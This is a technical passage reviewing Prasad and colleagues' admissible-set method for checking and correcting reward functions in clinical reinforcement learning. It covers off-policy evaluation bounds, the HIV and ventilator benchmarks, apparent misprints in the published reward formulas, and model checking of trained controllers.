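Prasad and colleagues used the same consistency test to look for a reward close to the designer's proposed one, rather than a cautious policy. They had to work without a simulator.

### The consistent set

Write $\mu_b$ for the feature expectations of recorded practice and μ for those of the best policy under the proposed weights w. The weights are in the *consistent set* if

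$$\frac{1}{\Delta_c} \;\le\; \frac{w \cdot \mu_b}{w \cdot \mu} \;\le\; \Delta_c, \qquad \Delta_c \ge 1.$$

Under w₂ in the route example, the expert's value is 70 and the best value is 90. The ratio is 0.78, so w₂ passes only if Δc is at least 1.29.

Huang and colleagues limited the difference between the two values. Prasad and colleagues limited the ratio instead, because the estimated values vary so much in size. Doubling every weight doubles the difference but doesn't change the ratio. The ratio makes sense only if both values are positive, so Prasad and colleagues added a constant to the reward where necessary, which also changes the ratio.

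With exact values, only one of the limits can matter, although they are described as symmetric, letting the new policy score somewhat above or below recorded practice. Recorded practice can't score higher than the best policy, so the exact ratio never exceeds 1. A computed ratio above 1 means that the learning algorithm stopped at a poor policy or that the estimate of that policy's value is too low.

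### Estimating a new policy from old records

To estimate μ for a new policy, Prasad and colleagues reweight the records by *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to records in which the clinicians happened to do what the new policy would have done. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, introduced the version they use, called per-decision importance sampling. For N records it gives

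$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \gamma^t \rho_t^{(n)} \phi_t^{(n)}, \qquad \rho_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

Each ratio compares the new policy's probability of the recorded action with the clinicians' probability of the same action.

For example, a new policy that keeps the tube in at hour 0 and removes it at hour 1 could be evaluated on the records of 100 similar patients. At hour 0, clinicians kept the tube in for 80 of the patients, so each of those records gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. At hour 1, they removed it for 20 of those 80, so the weight of those 20 records rises to 1.25/0.25 = 5. All the other records have a weight of zero by then. The weights add up to 100 at both hours (80 × 1.25 and 20 × 5), so the weighted records represent all 100 patients each time.

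The features at hour 0 keep the weight of 1.25 because later decisions can't affect what has already happened. Older versions of the method multiply the whole run by its final weight, which adds noise. Precup and colleagues prove that the per-decision estimate is correct on average. It requires that the clinicians had some chance of choosing each action that the new policy takes, and that the designer knows what that chance was. Ward staff don't record these probabilities, so in practice the designer has to estimate them too.

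*Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019), which presents an earlier version of the method, prints the weight as a single ratio for the current hour, while the 2020 paper uses the full product. With the single ratio, each of the 20 remaining records in the example would have a weight of 4 at hour 1, and the group would represent only 80 patients.

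The number of useful records shrinks quickly as runs get longer. If clinicians have a 95% chance of agreeing with the new policy each hour, only about 2.5% of records still match it after three days, and each has a weight of about 40. The estimate is still correct on average, but it depends on a few patients.

### How low the true value could be

The designer therefore also needs a lower bound on the new policy's value. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved one that uses only the observed data, and Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, applied it to reweighted returns. With probability at least 1 − δ,

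$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \bar{X} - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} - \frac{7\,b\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)}.$$

X̄ is the average reweighted return of the N records, and V is the sample variance of those returns. The returns must lie between 0 and b. The middle term measures the spread of the data, and the last term allows for rare large values that may not have appeared in the records.

Suppose that every record matching the new policy throughout has a return of 1. If a quarter of the records match, each of them has a weight of 4, and the average is 0.25 × 4 = 1. If one in 100 matches, the weight is 100 and the average is again 1. The bounds are very different (δ = 0.05):

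| Records | Share that match | Average | Spread term | Range term | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 4 | 1.00 | 0.149 | 0.034 | **0.817** |
| 100 | 1 in 4 | 1.00 | 0.473 | 0.348 | **0.179** |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.00 | 0.855 | 0.862 | **−0.717** |

The last bound is useless, since no return in this example can be below zero.

The value of b is easy to get wrong. The bound applies to reweighted returns, so b has to include the largest possible weight, which makes it 4 or 100 in the table. Prasad and colleagues define b as the highest value a policy can achieve, which would be 1 here. In a simple driving task, Thomas and colleagues found that a reweighted return could in principle exceed a billion, although the largest in 100,000 runs was about 316. The average was 0.191, and the formula gave a lower bound of −129,703. Capping each reweighted return at about 100 raised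 the bound to 0.154, which is still valid because capping can only lower the average.

Another option is bootstrapping, which resamples the records at random many times and measures how much the estimate varies. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), this needs less data than exact bounds, which can require prohibitively large amounts, but its confidence level is only approximate.

### The evaluable set

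A reward is in the *evaluable set* if the lower bound on its best policy's value is at least a share 1 − Δe of the estimate. To apply this test to any weights, Prasad and colleagues work out a bound for each feature and combine the bounds:

$$w \cdot \mu_{lb} \;\ge\; (1-\Delta_e)\; w \cdot \hat\mu$$

$\mu_{lb}$ contains the low end of the confidence range for each feature with a positive weight and the high end for each feature with a negative weight. For example, if the reward penalises reintubation, the test uses the highest number of reintubations that is plausible given the records.

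The test differs from the original bound in two ways. First, it adds up the features separately, which can make it too strict. If two features with opposite weights always rise and fall together, their errors cancel in the value, but the test subtracts both. Second, Prasad and colleagues drop the range term, which makes the test more lenient, and rely on Δe to account for it. This is only approximate, because the range term is a larger share of the value for some policies than for others. In the example with 100 records, the lower bound is 53% of the estimate without the range term and 18% with it. At Δe = 0.8, the limit is 20%, so the policy passes without the range term and fails with it.

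The 2019 version by Prasad and colleagues reverses the inequality in both the definition and the algorithm. As written, the inequality accepts only rewards that can't be evaluated well from the records. The 2020 paper corrects this.

### Algorithm 1: testing a proposed reward

The *admissible set* contains every reward that is both consistent and evaluable. The designer can't list its members, because there are infinitely many policies to compare, but can test any given weights. Prasad and colleagues train a policy on the proposed reward using the records, estimate its μ and $\mu_{lb}$, and run three tests:

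| Test | Reject the weights if | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | w·μ > Δc (w·μ_b) | The new policy scores too far above recorded practice |
| Floor | w·μ_b > Δc (w·μ) | The new policy scores too far below it |
| Evaluability | (1 − Δe)(w·μ) > w·μ_lb | The records leave too much doubt about the new policy's value |

The floor also rules out policies that the records don't cover at all. If the clinicians never took the new policy's opening action, every record has a weight of zero. The estimated value is then zero with no spread, so the policy passes the evaluability test but doesn't meet the floor.

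When a reward fails, the algorithm also returns the inequality it broke, so the search can rule out other weights at the same time. In optimisation, a procedure that does this is called a *separation oracle*. In the route example with Δc = 1.2, the reward w₂ fails the ceiling because 90 is more than 1.2 × 70 = 84. Now mix the rewards, with a share a of w₁ and the rest of w₂. The top route is worth 70 + 30a and the bottom route 90, so the broken inequality becomes

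$$90 \le 1.2\,(70 + 30a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \ge \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

One trained policy has ruled out every mixture with less than one-sixth of w₁.

If the learning algorithm is weak, it may miss the policy that would have exposed a bad reward, so the test accepts that reward. Huang and colleagues show that with an approximate learner, their test still accepts every consistent reward but may also accept some that aren't quite consistent. Prasad and colleagues rely on this result for their test, but that result assumes the designer can calculate each policy's feature expectations exactly. When the expectations are noisy estimates from records, the test can also reject a good reward. For instance, a few heavily weighted patients who did unusually well may push the new policy above the ceiling.

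### Algorithm 2: searching for the nearest admissible reward

If the proposed reward fails, Prasad and colleagues search for a replacement. Each of the T rounds has three steps:

1. Add up the weights from all earlier rounds, add random noise, and train a policy on the resulting reward.
2. Estimate this policy's feature expectations, add more noise, and work out the inequalities from Algorithm 1.
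3. Find the weights that satisfy these inequalities and are closest to the designer's proposal, measured as the straight-line distance ‖w − w_init‖.

The final reward is the average of the weights from all rounds, and the final policy picks one of the trained policies at random.

The search adapts a method called follow-the-perturbed-leader, which Huang and colleagues used to find their cautious policy. They treated the problem as a game between the agent and an opponent who chooses the worst consistent reward. In each round, both sides pick the best reply to everything the other has done so far, plus some noise. Huang and colleagues prove that with k features, and with probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the averaged policy's guaranteed value falls short of the best possible by at most

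$$\frac{k^2\left(6 + 4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\right)}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

This guarantee doesn't carry over to the search for a nearby reward, because the proof assumes an opponent who picks the worst reward, whereas Prasad and colleagues pick the one closest to the proposal. The rounds are also far too few for the guarantee to be useful. With three features, 20 rounds and ξ = 0.05, the formula allows a shortfall of about 26, although no policy is worth more than 3. Each random number can be as large as 13.4, while each earlier round contributes weights that add up to about 1, so the noise largely determines which policies the early rounds examine.

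Each round also uses only the inequalities from a single policy, not the whole admissible set, so the averaged weights may still fail the test. A designer should run Algorithm 1 on them again.

The nearest admissible reward may not change the controller's behaviour. In the route example, the admissible mixture closest to w₂ contains one-sixth w₁. Under this reward, the top route is worth 75 and the bottom route is still worth 90, so the controller still takes the route the expert avoided. The top route becomes better only when the mixture contains more than two-thirds w₁. By design, the search stops at the edge of the admissible set, where the new policy departs from recorded practice as much as Δc allows.

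Training a new policy in every round probably takes most of the computing time. In the 2019 version, Prasad and colleagues report about 42 seconds per round, whether the reward has three features or 100. The additional features were random noise, so the test shows that the time per round stays level as features are added, but not that the search can correct 100 meaningful weights.

### Choosing the thresholds

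Δc limits how much higher the new policy may score than recorded practice under the proposed reward. A value of 1.1 allows a score up to 10% higher, and a value of 2 allows up to twice the score. A designer who trusts the clinicians should choose a value near 1. Prasad and colleagues recommend a larger value if the records come from badly biased experts.

Δe sets how much uncertainty about a policy's value the designer will accept. At 0.1, the lower bound has to be at least 90% of the estimate. At 0.8, it only has to be 20%, so a policy can pass even if the records are consistent with a value one fifth of the estimate.

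Variation among clinicians affects the two thresholds differently. If some clinicians extubate early and others late, the records contain evidence about both, so more rewards can be evaluated. But the consistency test compares each reward with the average clinician, so a reward that matches the best clinician may still fail.

Prasad and colleagues give no formula for either threshold. If both are very tight, no reward passes, or only the one the experts were already pursuing, and if both are very loose, nearly every reward passes. In their benchmark tests, they counted how many weights in a grid passed at different thresholds, then tightened the thresholds until exactly three were left. Thresholds chosen to give a shortlist of a certain length don't reflect how much risk the ward should accept. A better approach would be to set Δe first, from the worst value that would still justify using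 the policy. The designer could then set Δc by asking clinicians how much improvement over current practice they would find believable.

### The two-dimensional map

The simplest demonstration uses an agent on a square map. The true reward is 0.5x + 0.5y, so the agent should head for the top right corner. Prasad and colleagues trained a policy on this reward and recorded 1,000 runs, in which the agent sometimes moved left by mistake. They then trained one policy for each choice of candidate weights and tested whether those weights passed.

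When Δc was 17 or more, about half of the candidates were consistent, including every reward with a weight above 0.5 on at least one coordinate. When Δc was 3, only the true reward passed. When the other test was used alone with Δe = 0.1, again only the true reward passed.

In between, the two sets overlapped heavily, but neither contained the other. The records include many moves to the left and hardly any downwards. Rewards that send the agent left therefore got a tighter lower bound than rewards that send it down, even though both directions lead away from the goal. The evaluability test measures only whether the records cover a behaviour, so a mistake that experts often make is easy to evaluate. Only the consistency test can count against a reward that encourages such a mistake.

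### Mountain Car and Acrobot

Prasad and colleagues also used two standard control tasks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car in a valley has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In Acrobot, a two-link arm has to swing its free end above a certain height. The expert in each task had learned from a reward of −1 per step until it reached the goal, and the records contained 1,000 of its runs with some random actions mixed in. The candidate rewards had three features: a position, a velocity, and an indicator that is +1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. For Acrobot, the position is the cosine of the first link's angle.

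The admitted rewards formed clusters, typically with a positive weight on the goal. The shortlists of three are more mixed:

| Task | Δc | Δe | Admitted weights (position, velocity, goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 1.10 | 0.27 | (0, 0.2, 0.8), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), (0.4, −0.4, 0.2) |
| Acrobot | 1.10 | 0.29 | (−0.2, 0, 0.8), (−0.8, −0.2, 0), (−0.2, −0.2, 0.6) |

The last Mountain Car reward function rewards negative velocity, and one of the Acrobot reward functions gives the goal no weight. Prasad and colleagues interpret these as useful shaping, because the car has to reverse to gain momentum and the arm has to swing. That may be why they work here, but neither has the potential-based form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe, so both would fail the shaping check of Knox and colleagues. The admissible-set test measures only the value and coverage of the resulting policy, so it can't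 distinguish a reward that measures the goal from one that happens to produce similar behaviour in this environment.

The shortlists also depend on the details of the method. The 2019 version by Prasad and colleagues used different definitions and thresholds, and none of the rewards it shortlisted for these two tasks appears in the 2020 list.

### Correcting a reward for HIV treatment

The last benchmark is a simulator of HIV infection. At each step, the controller gives the patient no treatment, one of two drugs, or both. The true reward is

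$$R = -0.1V + 10^3 E - 2\cdot 10^4 (0.7 d_1)^2 - 2\cdot 10^3 (0.3 d_2)^2,$$

where V is the amount of virus, E is the number of white blood cells that target it, and d₁ and d₂ are 1 when the patient gets the drug and 0 otherwise. The first drug costs 9,800 points per step and the second 180, which represents their side effects.

Prasad and colleagues rewrite this reward with three features: the virus, the white cells, and a combined drug term c₁d₁ + c₂d₂. They suppose that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad but not how much it matters, and so proposes ⅓[−1, 1, −1]. They run 20 rounds of Algorithm 2 with Δc = 2.0 and Δe = 0.8.

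| Reward | Virus | White cells | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's first attempt | −0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| After correction | −0.11 | 0.57 | −0.32 |
| True reward, as the paper states it | −0.1 | 0.5 | **+0.4** |

The first two corrected weights are close to the true ones, but the drug weight has the opposite sign. Whether this is a failure depends on the sign of the drug feature. The original formula subtracts points for drugs, and a weight of +0.4 can reproduce it only if c₁ and c₂ are negative, at −24,500 and −450. With those values, a positive weight penalises drugs, and both the first attempt and the corrected reward give the controller points for administering them.

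The rest of the paper uses the opposite convention. It describes negative drug weights as penalties and advises a designer who wants fewer side effects to choose a reward with a negative weight on treatment. This requires positive constants, which make the true drug weight −0.4. A sign error in the stated true weights seems the most likely explanation for the conflict, since the designer's first attempt would then be sensible and the correction would succeed. In that case, the correction reduces the straight-line distance to the true weights from 0.29 to 0.11. If the stated weights are right, the distance falls only from 0.79 to 0.72, and the corrected reward still encourages drug use.

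Even on the favourable reading, the correction improves the virus penalty but not the drug penalty. Relative to the weight on white cells, the virus penalty was five times too high in the first attempt and is within 4% of the right value in the corrected reward. The drug penalty went from 25% too high to 30% too low.

A second run started from [0, 1, 0], which rewards only white cells, and ended at [−0.14, 0.83, −0.04]. Prasad and colleagues say this adds appropriate penalties for the virus and for drugs, but the drug penalty is tiny. It is about 0.05 times the size of the white-cell weight, while the true ratio is 0.8 (−0.4 against 0.5).

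The test constrains the drug term very little in this task. With Δc = 1.2 and Δe = 0.28, it admitted three rewards: [0, 0.4, 0.6], [−0.6, 0.2, 0.2] and [−0.2, 0.4, −0.4]. The drug weight is positive in two of them and negative in the third, so at least one encourages the controller to prescribe drugs, whichever sign convention is right. A clinician would have to notice this and remove that reward by hand.

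The benchmark also favoured the method because the simulated expert had learned from the true reward, making the assumption that experts pursue reasonable aims true by construction. Prasad and colleagues judge the correction by its weights, although the simulator could have directly measured the health of simulated patients under the resulting policy.

It is also unclear which settings produced the corrected weights. The 2019 version by Prasad and colleagues reports the same results as the 2020 paper for both starting points, to two decimal places, although it defined consistency differently, printed the evaluability test in reverse and used a Δe of 0.6. Its consistency threshold, ε = 1.0, did not limit how far the new policy could outscore the expert. A search with 20 rounds of random noise would be unlikely to reach identical weights under different conditions, so the 2020 paper probably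 carried the figures over from the 2019 version. Anyone who wants to rely on the method should rerun this benchmark with the corrected definitions, which requires only a simulator and 20 rounds of training for each starting point.

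## What the admissible-set test shows, and where it fails

Prasad and colleagues could compare their corrected weights with the true reward in the HIV simulator, where it was known. Nobody knows the true reward for ventilator patients, so in that study they judged the search by how well past records supported the policies it produced.

### The ventilator study

Prasad and colleagues took 6,883 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They trained policies on 3,000 of them and kept 3,883 for testing. The three reward features are meant to penalize ventilation beyond 48 hours, reintubation and abnormal vital signs.

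The data include only patients who left hospital alive. Prasad and colleagues used the same filter in their 2017 weaning study, reasoning that better weaning wouldn't prevent most deaths in intensive care. That is plausible, but the filter also removes anyone who died because the tube came out too early, so the remaining records make early extubation look safer than it was. No choice of weights can correct this, because none of the three features measures death.

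The first attempt was [1, 0, 0], which penalises only time on the ventilator. With Δc = 1.8 and Δe = 0.4, the search changed it to [0.72, 0.14, 0.14], which penalises all three harms. Prasad and colleagues repeated the search from three other starting points. The table also gives each policy's effective sample size from both versions of the paper. This measures how many patients' worth of evidence supports the policy.

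| First attempt (duration, reintubation, vital signs) | After the search, 2020 | Effective sample size, 2020 | Effective sample size, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0] | [0.72, 0.14, 0.14] | 8 → 14 | 2.0 → 13.3 |
| [0, 1, 0] | [−0.07, 0.77, 0.16] | 304 → 352 | 24.6 → 32.7 |
| [0, 0, 1] | [0.15, **−0.21**, 0.66] | 32 → 37 | 113.1 → 119.1 |
| [⅓, ⅓, ⅓] | [0.24, 0.51, 0.25] | 16 → 33 | 79.9 → 95.6 |

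The third result should worry a clinician because its negative weight on reintubation turns a penalty into a bonus. The reintubation feature is −1 or 0, so the controller gains 0.21 points for every hour a patient spends off the ventilator before staff have to put the tube back. The effective sample size went up even though the search had moved from a reward that ignored reintubation to one that encourages it.

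### The reward terms as printed

The 2020 paper defines the duration feature, for a patient on the ventilator, as

$$\phi_1 = -\min\big(0,\ \tanh 0.1\,(D_t - 48)\big),$$

where $D_t$ is the number of hours on the ventilator so far. The function tanh is negative for negative inputs and positive for positive ones, and it levels off at −1 and 1. The formula is therefore positive before 48 hours and zero afterwards, so a positive weight rewards the first two days on the ventilator and never penalises the rest. Replacing min with max gives the penalty that the text describes.

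| Hours on the ventilator | As printed | With max in place of min |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 40 | +0.66 | 0 |
| 56 | 0 | −0.66 |
| 84 | 0 | −1.00 |

The 2019 version by Prasad and colleagues has the same formula. Both versions also have an error in the vital-signs term, which counts a measurement as abnormal if it is below the minimum or below the maximum, rather than above it. With an upper limit of 130 for heart rate, as in the 2017 study, a normal rate of 80 counts as abnormal and a rate of 150 doesn't.

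These are probably misprints, since the discussion of the results fits the description and not the formulas. If the code matched the formulas, the results would mean almost the opposite: [1, 0, 0] would reward keeping patients on the ventilator for two days. Anyone who reuses the reward should correct both terms first.

The reintubation term has a problem that is harder to explain as a misprint. It subtracts a point for every hour off the ventilator before a reintubation, however much later the reintubation happens, so patients who stay off longer before being reintubated are penalised more. At the study's discount factor of 0.9 per hour, the penalty is 1.9 for a patient reintubated after two hours and 9.6 for one reintubated after 30 hours. The term also depends on what happens after each hour, while per-decision importance sampling weights each hour only by the decisions up to that point.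 The estimate therefore combines the new policy's earlier decisions with the clinicians' later ones. Applying a single penalty at the hour of reintubation would solve both problems.

The discount factor also weakens the duration penalty. A reward 48 hours away counts for about 0.6% of its full weight, so even a correctly written penalty for long ventilation has almost no effect on decisions in the first few hours.

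### What an effective sample size of 14 can support

If record n has weight $\rho_n$ after reweighting, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n \rho_n\right)^2}{\sum_n \rho_n^2}.$$

Four records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one of them has a weight of 10 and the others have 1, the effective sample size is 13²/103, or about 1.6, because the estimate depends mostly on a single patient.

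In ventilator data, a few patients can easily carry most of the weight in a policy's estimated value. Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, trained policies to choose pressure settings and tested them on 1,457 patients. One policy had a high estimated value, but two patients carried 46% and 25% of the total weight, so the effective sample size can't exceed about 3.6. Removing those two patients reduced the lower bound on the policy's value.

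An effective sample size of 14 is too small to show that a weaning policy is safe. If none of 14 equally weighted patients needed a second intubation, the true rate could still be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence). If the estimated rate were 20%, its standard error would be about 11 percentage points. In the three-step ventilator example, the choice between a penalty of 4 and one of 5 depended on whether the reintubation rate was above 18.5% or above 22%. Even with 352 patients, the standard error is about 2 points, too large to settle that choice. An estimate accurate to within 1.5 points would need about 2,700 patients.

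A policy with an effective sample size of 14 may not pass the evaluability test either. As a rough check, suppose every record that matches the policy has the same return. At δ = 0.05, the lower bound is then about 27% of the estimate, while Δe = 0.4 requires 60%. Reaching 60% takes an effective sample size of about 46, which only one of the four corrected rewards achieves. The actual bounds may be better because per-decision weighting makes early rewards less noisy.

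Prasad and colleagues also shortened the test records to about 20 steps before calculating these figures, which makes the results look better. Suppose the policy and the clinicians agree with the same probability at every step, and each test admission supplies one record. If they agree 75% of the time, 14 of the 3,883 records would still match after 20 steps, and if they agree 89% of the time, 352 would. Over three days of hourly decisions, even at 89%, less than one record would match on average.

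The increases are weak evidence that the search works. The effective sample size rose from all four starting points, and Prasad and colleagues measured it on patients whose records they had not used in training. But they report only one search from each starting point, with random noise in every round, and two of the increases are only about 16%. The starting values vary by more than that between the 2019 and 2020 versions of the paper. For [0, 1, 0], the initial value was 24.6 in 2019 and 304 in 2020. Both versions describe the same number of admissions, the same discount factor and the same shortening of the records, so some other detail of the calculation or training must have a much larger effect than the search.

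A policy can also have a large effective sample size without being good for patients. Under [0, 1, 0], never removing a tube earns the highest possible return, zero. Patients on a ventilator usually stay on it from one hour to the next, so many short records would match such a policy. This may be why that start has by far the largest effective sample size in the 2020 results.

Volkers and colleagues found that training can also inflate the measure. They penalised policies for having a low effective sample size. Nearly all the training patients' records then counted equally, but on new patients the effective sample size was only about 10% of the total. The policy had learned to make its disagreements with the clinicians cancel out. In one training record, the clinicians had a 71% chance of choosing the recorded setting at the first step and the policy had a 4% chance, which cut the record's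 weight to 0.05. At most later steps, the policy was almost twice as likely as the clinicians to choose the recorded setting, so the weight rose to 3.3. Penalising the differences between the policy and the clinicians directly worked better, with an effective sample size of about 40% of the total on new patients at the same penalty setting.

### Caution inherited from past clinicians

When Prasad and colleagues plotted the rewards that passed both tests, most had a large negative weight on the duration penalty, which gives the controller points for keeping patients on the ventilator longer. They read this as a bias in the records. Such a bias would arise because physicians tend to delay extubation for fear that it will fail, as the group explained in its 2017 study. In the 2019 version, the admitted rewards instead had large weights on abnormal vital signs off the ventilator, which also favours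 waiting.

The corrected reward [0.72, 0.14, 0.14] is far from the 2020 cluster because its largest weight penalises duration. Rewards outside the cluster may also pass the test, but the distance is a good reason to rerun the test on the averaged weights.

The records also make the bias hard to correct. A successful extubation at hour 60 shows that the patient was ready by then, but not whether they were ready at hour 40. A failed attempt doesn't show how much longer the staff should have waited.

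Prasad and colleagues defend the test as a set of guardrails. It is meant to keep a new policy's performance close to the clinicians', without assuming that the clinicians were nearly optimal. They expect progress in small steps, with each deployed policy producing records that support the next.

A real improvement can fail this test. Suppose the reward counts days off the ventilator in the first ten. Clinicians remove the tube after seven days, which gives three ventilator-free days, and a new protocol safely removes it after four, which gives six. The ratio is 2, so the reward fails at Δc = 1.8 even though it measures the right thing. The hospital could instead move extubation first to day 5 (a ratio of 5/3, or 1.67) and then, with new records, to day 4 (6/5, or 1.2). But the designer would have to knowingly start with the wrong reward, one whose best policy is extubation on day 5, and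 some patients would spend an extra day on the ventilator.

That seems a reasonable trade-off when a designer can't yet tell an improvement from an omission in the formula. But the defence works only if the hospital goes through the steps. Prasad and colleagues carried out a single round on old records and never used their final policy to treat a patient. A hospital that stops after one round has a controller that largely preserves current practice, including its mistakes.

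### Adding a constant changes the verdict

If the hospital counts free days over 30 days instead of 10, current practice scores 23 and the new protocol scores 26. The ratio drops from 2 to 1.13, so the reward now passes the test it failed before, although the patients and treatments are the same.

The consistency test compares values by their ratio, and a ratio depends on where the scale starts. Adding a constant can therefore reverse the verdict even when the best policy stays the same, as in this example with Δc = 2:

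| Added to both values | Recorded practice | Best policy | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 2.50 | Fail |
| 14 | 18 | 24 | 1.33 | Pass |
| 140 | 144 | 150 | 1.04 | Pass |

In the two-dimensional map, Prasad and colleagues added 14 to the reward at every step to keep all values positive. The second row shows the effect for a one-step run. Over a long run with γ = 0.9, the added constant sums to 140, as in the last row, and almost any reward would pass. A threshold such as Δc = 1.8 therefore means little unless the designer also reports the constant.

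The paper gives no constant for the ventilator task, although the method needs one. If the features are penalties, as the text describes them, any reward with three positive weights has values of zero or below. The ceiling test fails when values are negative. For example, if recorded practice has a value of −10 and Δc is 2, the ceiling is −20, and even a policy identical to the clinicians' own exceeds it.

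This suggests another explanation for the cluster of admitted rewards. Without a constant, only a reward with at least one negative weight could take positive values and pass. Rewards for long ventilation would then have passed because of their sign, regardless of the clinicians' habits. Prasad and colleagues may well have added a constant without reporting it. Until someone repeats the study with a stated constant, the cluster is weak evidence of the clinicians' habits.

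The original test by Huang and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because it limits the difference between the two values, and that difference is 6 in every row of the table. A designer who prefers the ratio should fix the zero point before looking at any results, for example at the value of a policy that everyone agrees is the worst acceptable one.

### When a rejection rules out good rewards

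When a reward fails, the search uses the inequality it violated as a cut to exclude other rewards. This is safe only if the cut never excludes a reward that would have passed. Prasad and colleagues rely on both sets being *convex*, meaning that if two rewards pass, every mixture of them passes too. They say both sets are convex if the learning algorithm always finds the best policy. The calculations below check that claim and do not come from their paper.

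The claim is correct for the consistent set. With exact, positive values the floor can't fail, so only the ceiling is left, which requires

$$w\cdot\mu \;\le\; \Delta_c\,(w\cdot\mu_b) \quad \text{for the best policy under } w.$$

If the best policy meets this limit, every other policy does too. The consistent set is therefore the set of weights that satisfy one linear inequality for each possible policy, which makes it convex. A cut from any policy removes no consistent rewards, because they all satisfy it already.

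The floor can still wrongly exclude a reward during the search, because the search applies each policy's inequalities to all rewards. In the two-route example with Δc = 1.05, training on w₂ produces the bottom route, which is worth 90 under both rewards. Its floor then excludes any reward that assigns the expert's route a value above 94.5. This excludes w₁, under which the expert's route is worth 100, even though that route is the best one under w₁.

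The evaluable set need not be convex at all. Suppose a run consists of one decision between three actions:

| Action | Features | Share of records | Spread term for a policy that always chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 49.5% | 0.087 |
| B | (0, 1) | 49.5% | 0.087 |
| C | (0.8, 0.8) | 1% | 0.684 |

The calculation uses 1,000 records, with shares exactly as in the table, and sets δ = 0.05 and Δe = 0.2. The spread term is the amount the lower bound subtracts from each non-zero feature. The calculation leaves out the range term, as Prasad and colleagues do, and including that term wouldn't change any of the results.

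| Reward weights | Best action | Estimated value | Lower bound | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A | 1.0 | 0.913 | 0.80 | Pass |
| (0, 1) | B | 1.0 | 0.913 | 0.80 | Pass |
| (0.5, 0.5) | C | 0.8 | 0.116 | 0.64 | **Fail** |

The first two rewards each lead to an action that is common in the records, but the third, an equal mixture of the two, leads to an action that appears in only ten. The admissible set is therefore not convex.

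The cut makes this worse. For the failed reward, the algorithm returns

$$(0.64 - 0.116)\,(w_1 + w_2) \le 0, \quad\text{or simply}\quad w_1 + w_2 \le 0.$$

This cut excludes both rewards that passed. At Δc = 2 they also pass the consistency test, because recorded practice is worth 0.503 under each and the best action is worth 1. Recorded practice is worth zero or less under every reward that satisfies the cut, so none of those can pass without an added constant. A single test of a reasonable first attempt has therefore removed every admissible reward from the search.

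According to the published proof, the inequality is linear in the weights. That is true for a fixed policy, but each reward has its own best policy, and each policy has its own amount of evidence. Weak evidence about action C doesn't matter for a reward under which the controller chooses A. The 2019 version defined the admissible set by requiring the inequality to hold for every policy. With the inequality's direction corrected, that set is convex, but in this example it would be empty because action C fails under any weights.

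Huang and colleagues describe a milder problem in their own test, which arises when the learning algorithm is only approximate. Suppose a reward is consistent if its best policy scores no more than 11, and the best score is 11.2 under each of three neighbouring rewards. If the algorithm finds the best policy for the middle reward but only a policy worth 10.9 for the outer two, the test wrongly accepts the outer two while rejecting their midpoint. The damage is limited because the cuts still never exclude a consistent reward. That guarantee doesn't cover evaluability, where cuts can exclude good rewards even when the algorithm is exact.

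A designer can avoid the problem by applying each evaluability failure only to the reward tested and testing the others separately, as Prasad and colleagues did with the grids of weights in their benchmarks. With three features and steps of 0.2, there are 102 weight combinations whose absolute values add up to 1. At 42 seconds each, the time they reported for one round of their search, testing all of them would take a little over an hour. Ten features give about 28,000 combinations, which would take about two weeks.

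## Verifying and limiting the trained controller

A controller can be unsafe even if its reward has passed every check. In Fox and colleagues' glucose simulator, for example, the failure rate depended heavily on which saved version of a controller they used, even though the reward was the same. The penalty bounds assume a learner that finds the exact optimum, and an estimate from patient records can depend on a handful of cases. The designer therefore has to examine the trained policy itself, and may want to limit what it can do.

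### Computing the probability of harm

Test runs can miss a rare failure, but model checking can calculate its probability. The designer first models the system as a Markov decision process, which doesn't need to include the rewards. Fixing the policy leaves one action per state, which turns the model into a *Markov chain*, in which the current state alone determines the probability of each next state. The designer then states a property, such as "the patient eventually needs a second intubation", and a program computes its probability.

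In a small invented example, a patient can be in one of three states, on the ventilator, safely off it, or reintubated, and the last two end the run. The table shows what happens under two policies on each day that a patient starts on the ventilator.

| Policy | Stays on | Comes off safely | Reintubated | Eventually reintubated | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 | **20%** | 2.5 |
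| Cautious | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.005 | **5%** | 10 |

Let x be the probability that a patient now on the ventilator eventually needs reintubation. Under *Prompt*, this happens today with probability 0.08, or the patient stays on with probability 0.6 and faces the same odds tomorrow:

$$x = 0.08 + 0.6x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 0.2$$

A larger model has one equation like this for each state, and the program solves them together. If the hospital accepts a risk of at most 10%, *Cautious* passes and *Prompt* fails. The calculation doesn't use the reward, so a mistake in the reward's weights can't affect the result.

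The program can also leave the policy unspecified and find the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy can achieve, which here are 5% and 20%. If the lowest probability is above the hospital's limit, no reward function can produce an acceptable controller in that model.

### A proof about sepsis treatment

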